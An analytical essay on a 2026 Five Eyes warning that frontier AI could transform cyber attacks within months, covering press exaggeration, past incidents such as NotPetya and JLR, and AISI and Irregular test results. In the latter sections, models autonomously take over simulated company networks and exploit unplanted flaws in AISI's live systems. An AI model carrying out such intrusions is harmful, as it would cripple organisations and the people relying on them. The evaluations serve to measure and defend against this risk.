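# Could frontier AI take down businesses and governments within months? The forecast and its evidence

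## What the Five Eyes agencies warned of in June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six government cyber security agencies published a three-page joint statement on artificial intelligence and hacking. The agencies are from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and they seldom warn the public together. They wrote that frontier AI models (the most capable general models at a given time) would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Within two days news outlets in several countries were reporting that AI able to take down, cripple or devastate governments and businesses was close. The agencies had not written that, although it could still be true.

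Stephanie Crowe signed the Five Eyes' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for the United Kingdom. David Imbordino, who runs the cyber security directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, signed for the United States. Their own job is defence, but all except Andersen work inside signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications, so they probably know things about foreign hacking that they cannot publish. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* have the same text except for spelling and the order of the names.

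The signatories addressed "leaders", mostly meaning company boards and executives, though a closing line also included technology vendors. They asked these people to find out how exposed their organisations are and who is accountable for it, to get basic protections right, to give their security chiefs authority and resources, and to keep up as the guidance changes. They then listed five practical actions, which they described as "not new", though now urgent. Reuters, in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026), called the statement "light on details" and mostly a restatement of core security advice, which seems fair.

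### How an attack on a network proceeds

The advice is meant to guard against attacks on an organisation's computers. In such an attack, the attacker usually gets into one part of the system, spreads to others, and then causes harm.

Entry means getting control of a first computer or account. The attacker may use a stolen password, trick an employee, or find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it writes an update, called a patch, to repair it, and every customer then has to install the patch.

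The first computer an intruder breaks into rarely holds what they want. They explore the network, collect more passwords and permissions, and move from machine to machine towards the databases, backups or other valuable targets. This takes time, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

The effect of an intrusion depends on what the intruder wants. Many intruders only copy data, and the victim goes on working, sometimes without noticing. Others erase files or encrypt them for ransom, and then work may stop. The effect is worse if they reach operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and freezers. Owners tend to patch those computers slowly, since installing an update may mean halting the equipment. The Five Eyes leaders singled out "operational systems with long update cycles" as a place where delay adds to the risk.

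A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits before a patch for it exists, so even diligent users have nothing to install. An n-day has a published patch that some users have not yet installed. Once the patch is published, attackers know about the vulnerability and can exploit it on systems that have not been updated. In May 2025 Horne's agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the time from disclosure to exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would "almost certainly" shrink it further.

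An AI model by itself produces text or code, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent is a model with tools and a goal that takes many steps by itself. According to the NCSC, attackers were almost certainly already using AI in 2025 to research victims, look for vulnerabilities, deceive employees, write simple malicious programs and sort through stolen data. These uses made skilled attackers faster and unskilled ones somewhat more capable. An agent that could carry out an entire attack unaided would be a bigger change, because the number of attacks would depend much less on how many people were able to mount them.

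Three of the agencies' five actions make it harder for attackers to get in: connecting fewer systems to the outside, patching faster, and dealing with old, unsupported software. The other two are limiting who can log in to critical systems, which slows an attack's spread, and rehearsing the response, which shortens its effects. A security adviser could have written much the same list ten years ago. The one new request is that defenders use AI to find their own flaws and notice odd behaviour sooner.

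### The two sentences about months

The agencies used "months" for two different things. Near the top of the statement, they wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and to transform offensive and defensive capabilities, on a timeline of months. Near the end, they wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years."

The timeline sentence is a capability forecast, a claim that models able to do something will exist by a certain date. The signatories made no dated event forecast, which would be a claim that something will actually happen by a certain date, such as attackers using such a model to shut down a hospital group by Christmas.

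The sentence is vague even as a capability forecast. The signatories do not specify whose expectations they mean. "Industry" could mean the AI developers, the security vendors or the companies that buy from both, and these groups presumably did not all expect the same thing. "The timeline" could run until models surpass the expectations, until the transformation begins, or until it is complete. The text does not make clear which reading is intended. On the mildest reading, the forecast was close to safe when the agencies published it, since Reuters was already reporting officials' growing concern over Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with a reputation for enabling complex hacks quickly. The forecast was bold on the strongest reading, in which both attack and defence look wholly different before 2027.

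The forecast also covers defence as much as attack, so it leaves the net effect open. Its wording gives only weak grounds for inferring a period in which attackers are ahead. The signatories wrote that AI "will help us improve cyber defence over time" and described the acceleration of threats in the present tense, but a few lines later they wrote that AI offers defenders powerful tools "at the same time" as it speeds up attacks.

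The sentence about outdated assumptions concerns planning. A company may have decided years ago that it could take a month to install patches, because attackers usually needed longer to produce an exploit. If AI cuts the attackers' time to days, that policy becomes unsafe, even if no one ever attacks the company. The claim is modest (assumptions "can" become outdated) and would be hard to dispute.

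Two of the signing agencies also announced the statement in their own words, and neither repeated the timeline sentence. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Crowe's parent agency, includes only the point about assumptions, and gives as the reason that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of vulnerabilities and their exploitation. The harms it lists are operational disruption, financial loss, exposure of sensitive data and regulatory penalties. The inclusion of regulatory penalties suggests that the agency was concerned mainly with risks to companies, rather than the collapse of a government.

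*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, does not contain the word "months". In it, Robinson did tell organisations to prepare for "a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents" and the resulting business disruption. This is closer to a forecast of events than the timeline sentence is, because she expected incidents to happen and to harm businesses. She gave no date, and no size beyond "significant". The choices of two press offices are weak evidence of what the six signatories meant, and someone may just have wanted a shorter text. Still, if the agencies had believed they were announcing the arrival of a weapon, all of them would probably have said when it would arrive.

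### What the agencies left out

The statement does not contain the words "take down", "cripple", "devastate" or "overwhelm". The worst outcome it describes is breaches escalating into "major operational and financial crises", which the signatories say preparation helps to prevent. Surprisingly, given the headlines, they never mention governments as victims, and the word "government" appears only in the names of two of their parent agencies.

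The agencies also named no model or company, as *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (Davies, 2026) pointed out. Diplomacy may explain the omission, since earlier that month the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models for foreign nationals, who include citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries.

The lack of any probability matters more, because one of the signing agencies, the British NCSC, has a system for expressing them. Its assessments use terms such as "remote chance", "unlikely", "realistic possibility" and "highly likely", each of which corresponds to a range of likelihoods. In May 2025, the NCSC called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems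 would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if protective measures lagged or stood still. Readers can dispute these judgements and, at the end of 2027, roughly check them. Thirteen months later, Horne signed a text that used none of these terms. From the two documents alone, a reader cannot tell whether his agency still considered fully automated attacks unlikely.

The signatories cited no evidence, though some was public. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already described Mythos as able at least to attack small targets without human help. Five days before the statement came out, Horne said in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, that his teams had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations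 around it in the year to May 2026. State actors were probably responsible for about 75% of these, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These figures would have given readers a measure of hostile state activity, but they do not separate out attacks involving AI, so they would not have supported the timeline sentence by themselves.

None of this shows that the agencies were bluffing. The statement was a call to action for company boards, not an intelligence assessment. Five governments had to agree on every line, and much of what the agencies know is secret. New Zealand's centre was getting access to frontier models at the time and working with the companies that supply them, so at least one agency had more than news reports to go on. An outsider should probably treat the statement as the opinion of well-placed experts who have not shown their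 reasoning and want boards to spend more on security. That opinion deserves some weight, but it cannot settle how dangerous the models are. Because the agencies never defined the outcome they had in mind, no later event could clearly prove them wrong.

### How the press made the warning stronger

Some outlets stayed close to the agencies' text. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, led with the advice that business leaders harden their networks. iTnews, in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*, interpreted the months in the warning as the time left to act, which is a plausible and less alarming reading.

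Other reports added to the agencies' warning. Stanciuc's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (2026) said the AI that could supercharge cyberattacks was months "from public release", although the agencies had written nothing about releases. Davies described models "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses" within months. Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, described models capable of major attacks that could "overwhelm the defenses" of governments and businesses. The opening of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* also erred in the other direction. It said powerful models could be used in attacks in a matter of months, when the agencies had written that adversaries "are already using AI".

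The phrase "taking down" seems to have come from the Guardian. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* credits that newspaper with the report that models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" were only months away. A notice from the United States Studies Centre (USSC) at the University of Sydney, whose expert Olivia Shen had spoken to the Guardian about the story, instead describes models capable of "devastating new cyber attacks on governments and businesses". The Guardian may have softened its headline after the first hours, or the two phrases may come from different parts of its coverage; the second-hand versions don't show which. The phrases also differ in meaning, because an attack can be devastating for one ministry while the government as a whole carries on.

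By 24 June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was reporting that the alliance had warned that AI "capable of crippling governments and businesses is close". It also cited unnamed officials who attributed part of the urgency to Chinese and Japanese models catching up faster than the agencies had expected. That may well be true, but the joint text doesn't mention any country's models. The headline of Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* departed furthest from the joint text by turning a forecast about capabilities into one about events, though the article itself was much more careful. NDTV's *'The Timeline Is Months'* wrongly attributed the warning to the council of bodies that oversee the Five Eyes agencies.

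The same few changes recur in the stronger versions of the forecast. They omit the defensive half. The agencies wrote only that capabilities would be transformed, but these versions describe models harming someone, add governments to businesses as the victims, and predict a result such as havoc, crippling or catastrophe.

The agencies are partly to blame for the headlines. Six security chiefs put "not years, it is months" into a rare joint statement in the same month that Washington restricted access to two AI models on security grounds, so they can hardly have expected cautious coverage. The statement gives some support to the press claim about businesses, since a "major operational crisis" may well mean that a company stops working for a while. The claim about governments might follow from the warning only with further premises about who gets hold of the models, how fast defenders react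 and how often a break-in stops operations, and the agencies supplied none of these.

Shen, whom both the Guardian and CNN interviewed, described a less dramatic danger when Regan asked her about the statement. She took the statement to mean that breaches will occur and only the timing is uncertain. She thought large corporations, which already invest in security, would be better prepared. She called small and medium-sized businesses that had invested too little "sitting ducks".

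## What "taking down" a business or a government would mean

The phrase "taking down governments and businesses", which The Decoder attributed to the Guardian, could describe anything from an online shop losing its payment page for an afternoon to a country whose ministries cannot pay anyone for a month. The forecast is nearly certain to come true under the mildest meaning and very bold under the strongest, so it makes little sense to estimate its likelihood before choosing a meaning.

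### Five levels of effect

The levels below rank attacks by how much work stops and for how long.

| Level | Effect | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A breach while work goes on | Thieves copy a customer database and the company trades as usual |
| 2 | One service out for hours or days | A council's online payments fail but its offices stay open |
| 3 | One organisation's main work stopped for days or weeks | A carmaker builds no cars |
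| 4 | Many organisations, a sector or a region stopped at once | Banks, ports and transport firms all lose their systems in the same week |
| 5 | A national government unable to perform essential functions for a prolonged period | For weeks the state cannot collect taxes, pay salaries or direct its police, even by hand |

"Main work" is whatever the organisation exists to do. A stoppage counts even if the victim caused it, because companies often switch off their own systems to contain an intruder. Level 4 requires the other organisations to stop too. If a supplier loses orders but stays open, the lost orders are a cost of the attack but do not raise its level.

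Taking down a business therefore means level 3. What taking down a government means is less clear. A ministry is a single organisation, so halting its work is also level 3, and halting several ministries at once is level 4. But most readers of the June headlines probably pictured level 5.

Existing official scales measure slightly different things. The British NCSC sorts incidents into six categories. The top one, a "national cyber emergency", is an incident that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life, according to Wired-Gov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*. That would cover level 5 and the worst of level 4. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, instead counts the organisations that lost at least £1,000 and adds up the losses. An event that costs more than £5 billion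 and affects more than 136,000 organisations falls into its highest category, 5, according to IT Brew (2025).

Most attacks fall far short of these thresholds. The UK government reports that 43% of British businesses, or over 600,000, experienced a breach or attack in a single year. In the year to September 2025, the NCSC managed 204 incidents that seriously affected essential services, public safety or the economy, about one for every 3,000 of those businesses. The comparison is crude, because the first figure can include failed attacks and the second can include incidents at public bodies, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

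### How far past incidents went

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released a destructive program, now known as NotPetya, against Ukraine. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how it worked. The attackers broke into a small Ukrainian firm that made tax software used by about 80% of the country's businesses, and hid a backdoor in the software's updates. The program then spread on its own, using an exploit stolen from the NSA and a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not have brought the files back. The networks of Ukrainian banks and transit hubs failed within seconds, which puts the attack at level 4.

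NotPetya also spread through company networks to firms far from the war. The Danish shipping line Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had installed the tax program on a computer in Odessa. Seventeen of its 76 ports stopped, its booking system failed, and after some days employees began taking orders over WhatsApp. The attack wiped the roughly 150 servers that controlled logins and access, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Staff flew its data to Britain and rebuilt the network from it. They took ten days to restore 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and nearly two months to recover fully.

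Maersk is a standard example of a company that a cyberattack took down, but it still moved about 80% of its usual volume, largely by hand. Maersk put the cost at up to $300 million but still told investors to expect a generally good performance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Level 3 seems right for the ports and the booking system, but it slightly exaggerates the effect on the company as a whole.

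The total cost of NotPetya is less certain than people usually suggest. The White House statement quoted by CNN (2018) said only "billions of dollars in damage", and the common figure of $10 billion comes second-hand, from reports of a White House assessment. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists eight large companies that NotPetya hit directly, with reported costs of about $1.8 billion in total. It estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion, about four times as much, and the 2023 journal version gives the same ratio. These figures leave out firms in Ukraine, hospitals and government agencies, so $10 billion could well be too low. The losses did not measurably reach the customers' own customers, which suggests that the damage faded fairly quickly along the supply chain.

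In May 2021, a criminal gang's ransomware struck the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States. The company then shut the pipeline itself for several days, according to Crosignani and colleagues. Petrol stations in the south-east ran dry, partly because drivers panicked. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, which excludes the cost of the shortage to everyone else. The company's stoppage was level 3, and the episode was briefly level 4 if stations with no fuel to sell count as stopped.

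The attacks on Costa Rica in 2022 are the most relevant to claims about governments. In April the Conti ransomware gang disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems, which stayed down for weeks, and attacked other public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. At the end of May another gang hit the social security fund that runs the public hospitals, and medical staff went back to paper. Estimates of the cost vary too much to trust any single total. This was level 4, with several parts of one state impaired together. But the country still transferred power on schedule, and its hospitals kept treating patients, with delays.

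The widest of these stoppages was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries stopped or slowed for hours, and a few for days. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. This was also level 4, but a mild case, because the update destroyed no data and CrowdStrike was helping to fix the problem. An attacker who controlled the same update channel would presumably neither spare the data nor help with repairs.

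Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, is the clearest case of level 3. JLR (2025) announced on 2 September 2025 that it had suffered a cyber incident and shut down all its global systems in response. Manufacturing began to restart on 8 October, after about five weeks, and was back to normal by mid-November. The company booked £196 million in direct costs. It also made a quarterly loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, partly because of American tariffs. In the next quarter its wholesale volumes were still 43.3% lower than a year before, which JLR (2026) attributes partly to the planned retirement of old Jaguar models.

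Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the attack's cost to the British economy at about £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The Centre called it the most economically damaging cyber event recorded in the country, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*, but rated it only 3 out of 5. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2025), found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% that September, which took 0.17 percentage points off the month's GDP, though restructuring at other plants contributed to the fall. The shutdown of one company was large enough to affect national output, and the state guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help, but this fell well short of taking down Britain.

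### Whether anything has reached level 5

No publicly known cyberattack has stopped a national government from functioning for a prolonged period. Costa Rica in 2022 and Ukraine in 2017 came closest, but both governments kept working. Some years ago, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that Britain had avoided a category 1 attack but some of its international partners had not, according to ITPro's *The UK will face a category one attack in the future*. Those attacks need not have stopped a government, because an attack can disrupt essential services badly enough to count as category 1 while ministers, courts and police keep working.

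This record is somewhat reassuring. NotPetya was a serious attempt by a capable state to cripple another country's critical infrastructure, and it fell well short. But there have been few such attempts. Criminals have little to gain from the collapse of a state, and governments able to try it may expect retaliation, so level 5 might be rare because almost nobody has wanted it enough. The scenarios that reach level 5 mostly involve a long failure of the power grid, which is a problem of physical equipment as much as software.

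Attacks at the lower levels, by contrast, have already happened. NotPetya, Colonial and Costa Rica all came before AI agents could do anything similar. A prediction in June 2026 that a cyberattack would take down some business within months was therefore very likely to come true, whatever happened to AI. A prediction that hackers would stop some part of some government was only slightly less likely to.

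### What AI would have to change

The forecast describes something new only if AI makes level 3 much more common, level 4 easier to reach, or level 5 achievable. The Five Eyes leaders wrote of greater speed, scale and sophistication, and of lower barriers for attackers. Past cases suggest that these factors matter to different degrees.

Lowering the skill an attack requires would probably matter least for a single stoppage. Colonial's attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. NotPetya took more expertise, since its makers hijacked a software supplier and combined a leaked American exploit with a password-stealing tool. If a model could supply that expertise to an ordinary gang, more people could attempt an attack at level 4. More people could also attempt one at level 3, but many of them already can.

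AI agents could put more businesses at risk by making attacks cheaper. Human intruders spend hours or weeks on each victim, so they choose victims worth the time. An agent that did the same work for a few dollars would make it profitable to attack a dental practice or a small parts supplier. Those firms have fewer people to notice an intruder and less money to recover with. Most of the resulting stoppages would be too small to make national news, but their combined effect could still be large.

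AI could hardly improve on the speed of an attack like NotPetya once it is inside a network, but it could shorten the earlier stages. NotPetya already moved faster than any human response. Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect their global network, and by then the damage was done. Microsoft released a patch for newer versions of Windows before the NSA's exploit leaked in April 2017, and the Russian attack came more than two months after the leak. Many organisations still had not installed the patch. If the attack had come within days of the leak, careful organisations would have been exposed as well.

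The biggest change would be the number of simultaneous targets. In the past, reaching level 4 has required something the victims shared, such as a tax program, a security product or a pipeline. Attackers working by hand cannot run a hundred separate intrusions at unrelated companies in one week, but many AI agents perhaps could. Three attacks as costly as the one on JLR would together exceed the Cyber Monitoring Centre's £5 billion threshold, although it would take about 27 to reach its threshold of 136,000 organisations. Recovery would also be slower, because the victims would compete for the same specialists. Up to 600 Maersk and Deloitte staff worked on Maersk's recovery at one time, and there are not enough such people for fifty companies of that size to recover at once.

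### From a capability to an event

A capability forecast can come true without anyone being harmed. The NSA kept its Windows exploit to itself for five years, according to Steinberg and colleagues. Throughout that time, a tool existed that could help stop companies around the world, but a forecast that it would do so that year would have been wrong. Laboratory tests can settle whether a capability exists. Settling a forecast of harm is much harder, because someone has to count stoppages and work out whether AI made a difference to them.

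Beyond their capability forecast, the agencies predicted only one event outright, "Breaches will occur", which has no date and needs nothing beyond level 1. The headlines need a longer argument:

1. Models can carry out serious attacks, or will be able to within months.
2. People or AI systems that would use the capability will have it.
3. Defenders will not close the gaps in time.
4. Enough of the resulting break-ins will become stoppages at level 3 or above.

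A capability forecast depends only on the claim about what models can do, while an event forecast depends on all four claims being true at the same time, before the forecast date.

If models cannot carry out serious attacks, AI will add little to the stoppages that human attackers already cause. The claim about access is separate because a capability does no damage while the only people who have it do not want to wreck companies. The Windows exploit helped cause a worldwide disaster only after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it, and the leak had nothing to do with how powerful the exploit was.

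The premise about defenders is needed because they can use the same warnings, and increasingly the same models, to repair flaws before attackers exploit them, though they often don't. Maersk's technical staff had planned and budgeted a redesign of the company's network security before 2017, but it never went ahead because the bonuses of the executives in charge did not depend on it. Companies can correct this kind of failure, so an argument that relies on it continuing needs to give a reason why it would.

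Finally, a break-in does not necessarily stop a firm from operating. Data breaches usually leave operations running, as Crosignani and colleagues point out, and even the NotPetya malware affected companies very unevenly. It crippled FedEx's European delivery business and cost the company about $400 million. It cost the advertising group WPP about $15 million, partly because WPP had never fully joined its systems together, so the damage had less room to spread. The comparison is loose because the two companies are in different trades.

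The expected number of stoppages in a year is the number of serious attempts, times the share that succeed in breaking in, times the share of break-ins that stop the victim's main work. As an example with invented numbers, if there are 10,000 attempts, 1% succeed, and a tenth of the successes cause a stoppage, there are ten stoppages. If cheap agents multiply the attempts by ten and nothing else changes, there are 100. If defenders also cut the success rate to 0.1%, there are ten again, even though the models are as capable as forecast.

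Each of the four premises is a matter of degree, and with many attackers and many targets, the premises can be false for most of them but true for some. It would therefore be a mistake to give each premise a probability and multiply the four without further thought, even though the result (41% if each is 80%) looks like a forecast. Very weak versions of the premises are enough for "at least one company stopped". A claim about hundreds of companies in one month needs much stronger versions, particularly about access and defence. For level 5, the fourth premise would also have to be that the break-ins disable a whole state, including its ability to manage on paper, which is a different claim from the one that Maersk and JLR support.

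## What tests show about the models' ability to attack

The claim that models can carry out serious attacks is the easiest of the four premises to check, because researchers can build a network, have a model attack it and measure how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published many such tests. Its results are strong evidence that by spring 2026 the best models could take over a small, undefended network, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same to a company with a security team.

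### Taking over a simulated company

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people practise and measure attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a range AISI built to imitate a company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range does not test breaking in. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

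In each run, a model gets one attempt and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain that the model learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. Complete runs matter more for the question of stoppages, because an intruder who controls the entire network could erase or encrypt all of it, which would probably mean level 3 for a company of that size. A thief who wants one database may need only half the steps.

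Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs by any model. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6.

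AISI published a second round of results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Anthropic had not launched a new model between the two rounds, so tracking progress by release dates would have missed the change. Anthropic's partners received the newer version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

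The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by July two further models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were close to completing the whole simulation (presumably on average), with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead. The Last Ones is therefore no longer much use for telling the best models apart.

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. However, Cooling Tower simulates only one site and has no defenders, and real plants vary widely.

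Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* put four models into two simulated environments, one of them a water-treatment control system, with a test designed to reward finding weaknesses without interrupting service. A good score would be evidence that a model tests carefully, but would not show that it could shut a plant down.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress with a separate collection of shorter tasks, each a self-contained exercise in finding and exploiting a weakness. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on the whole collection and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes,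 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. This means the model could reliably complete tasks like those in the collection that take an expert about 16 minutes, though the model itself may have taken more or less time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. Over six months the two estimates give:

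- with a doubling time of 8 months, 2^(6/8), or about 1.7 times;
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4 times.

A model that started at 16 minutes would reach 27 minutes on the slower trend and 39 minutes on the faster one. Over a full year, the starting figure would multiply by about 2.8 or 5.9, so the choice of estimate matters a lot for planning.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The collection has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. On the faster trend, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to only about 45 minutes by April 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

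AISI wrote that the two models might be an isolated break from the earlier pace or part of a faster trend, and that its curve was neither a prediction nor a law. This caution seems right, because two models are too few to distinguish an isolated jump from a faster trend. The models had also reached the limit of the test, whose longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how quickly their reliability would fall on longer tasks.

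The earlier estimate of 4.7 months is more robust. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research non-profit, uses different tasks, drawn from general software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Two organisations are unlikely to have made the same mistake with different tasks, although both rely on comparing models with a fairly small number of human experts.

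Much of the Five Eyes warning is probably based on these measurements. AISI wrote in May that the length of cyber tasks had doubled "on the order of months, not years", and the agencies used nearly the same words six weeks later. In July AISI wrote that the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted international warnings. If the agencies took their phrase from AISI, "months" originally described how fast test performance was growing, not how much time was left before an attack.

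Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete does not double the damage it can do. If the hardest part of an attack takes an expert two days, the attack might remain out of reach when a model goes from 16-minute tasks to 39-minute ones, then become possible after a later doubling. AISI said its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

### Finding and using flaws

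The people who build a cyber range plant vulnerabilities in it, while real attackers have to rely on already published flaws or find new ones.

The best models can exploit known kinds of weakness with very little help. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 to work on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. In these exercises, the attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, although a person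 sometimes had to step in when a process hung.

The researchers concluded that unskilled people could probably exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they could not already. They also saw one model save time by using what a different model had left behind on the target, which suggests that incomplete clean-up after one attack may make the next one faster. The tasks had no defenders, so the results do not show that a novice with an agent can now break into a bank. But the difference between a chatbot that advises a person and an agent that does the work was large, and it appeared within about eight months.

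Zero-days are harder, because there is no description to follow and there may be no flaw to find. Irregular, a company that tests AI models against real security problems, has 226 challenges built on current software and hardware, with nothing planted. Some require a new vulnerability, and others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for the model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026:

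| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved | 86 solved |

Astra solved more of the "hard" challenges than of the "medium" ones, so Irregular's difficulty predictions were evidently rough. The overall increase, from 15% to 38%, does not depend on those labels.

Astra found several zero-days in these tests, and the three that Irregular describes differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them. One was in a widely used open-source database and let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. A flaw like that could expose many organisations at once, as the Ukrainian tax program did in 2017. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that confines what a web page can do, so a real attacker would have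 needed a second flaw to escape it. The third let a phone app alter or delete text messages that it only had permission to read, which could hardly stop a business. A count of zero-days is therefore a poor measure of danger without a description of what each flaw allows.

AISI also had models attack its own live systems. It reported in July 2026 that several of them found and exploited critical flaws its engineers had not known about. The most capable models chained several flaws together to move between systems and reach data they had no permission to see. The flaws were mostly configuration mistakes and excessive permissions, which every large organisation has. This result is more worrying than another success on a cyber range because nobody had planted the flaws, and because AISI studies hacking and so presumably secures its systems more carefully than most organisations do.

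### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models on their potential to contribute to severe harm, and the top grade for cyber security is "Critical". In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out that grade for Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it went further and made Astra the first model to receive the grade. A model qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

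- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems, and no human has to intervene.
- Given only a broad goal, it can invent a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack.

"Hardened" means that the owner has closed the easy ways in and switched on extra protections.

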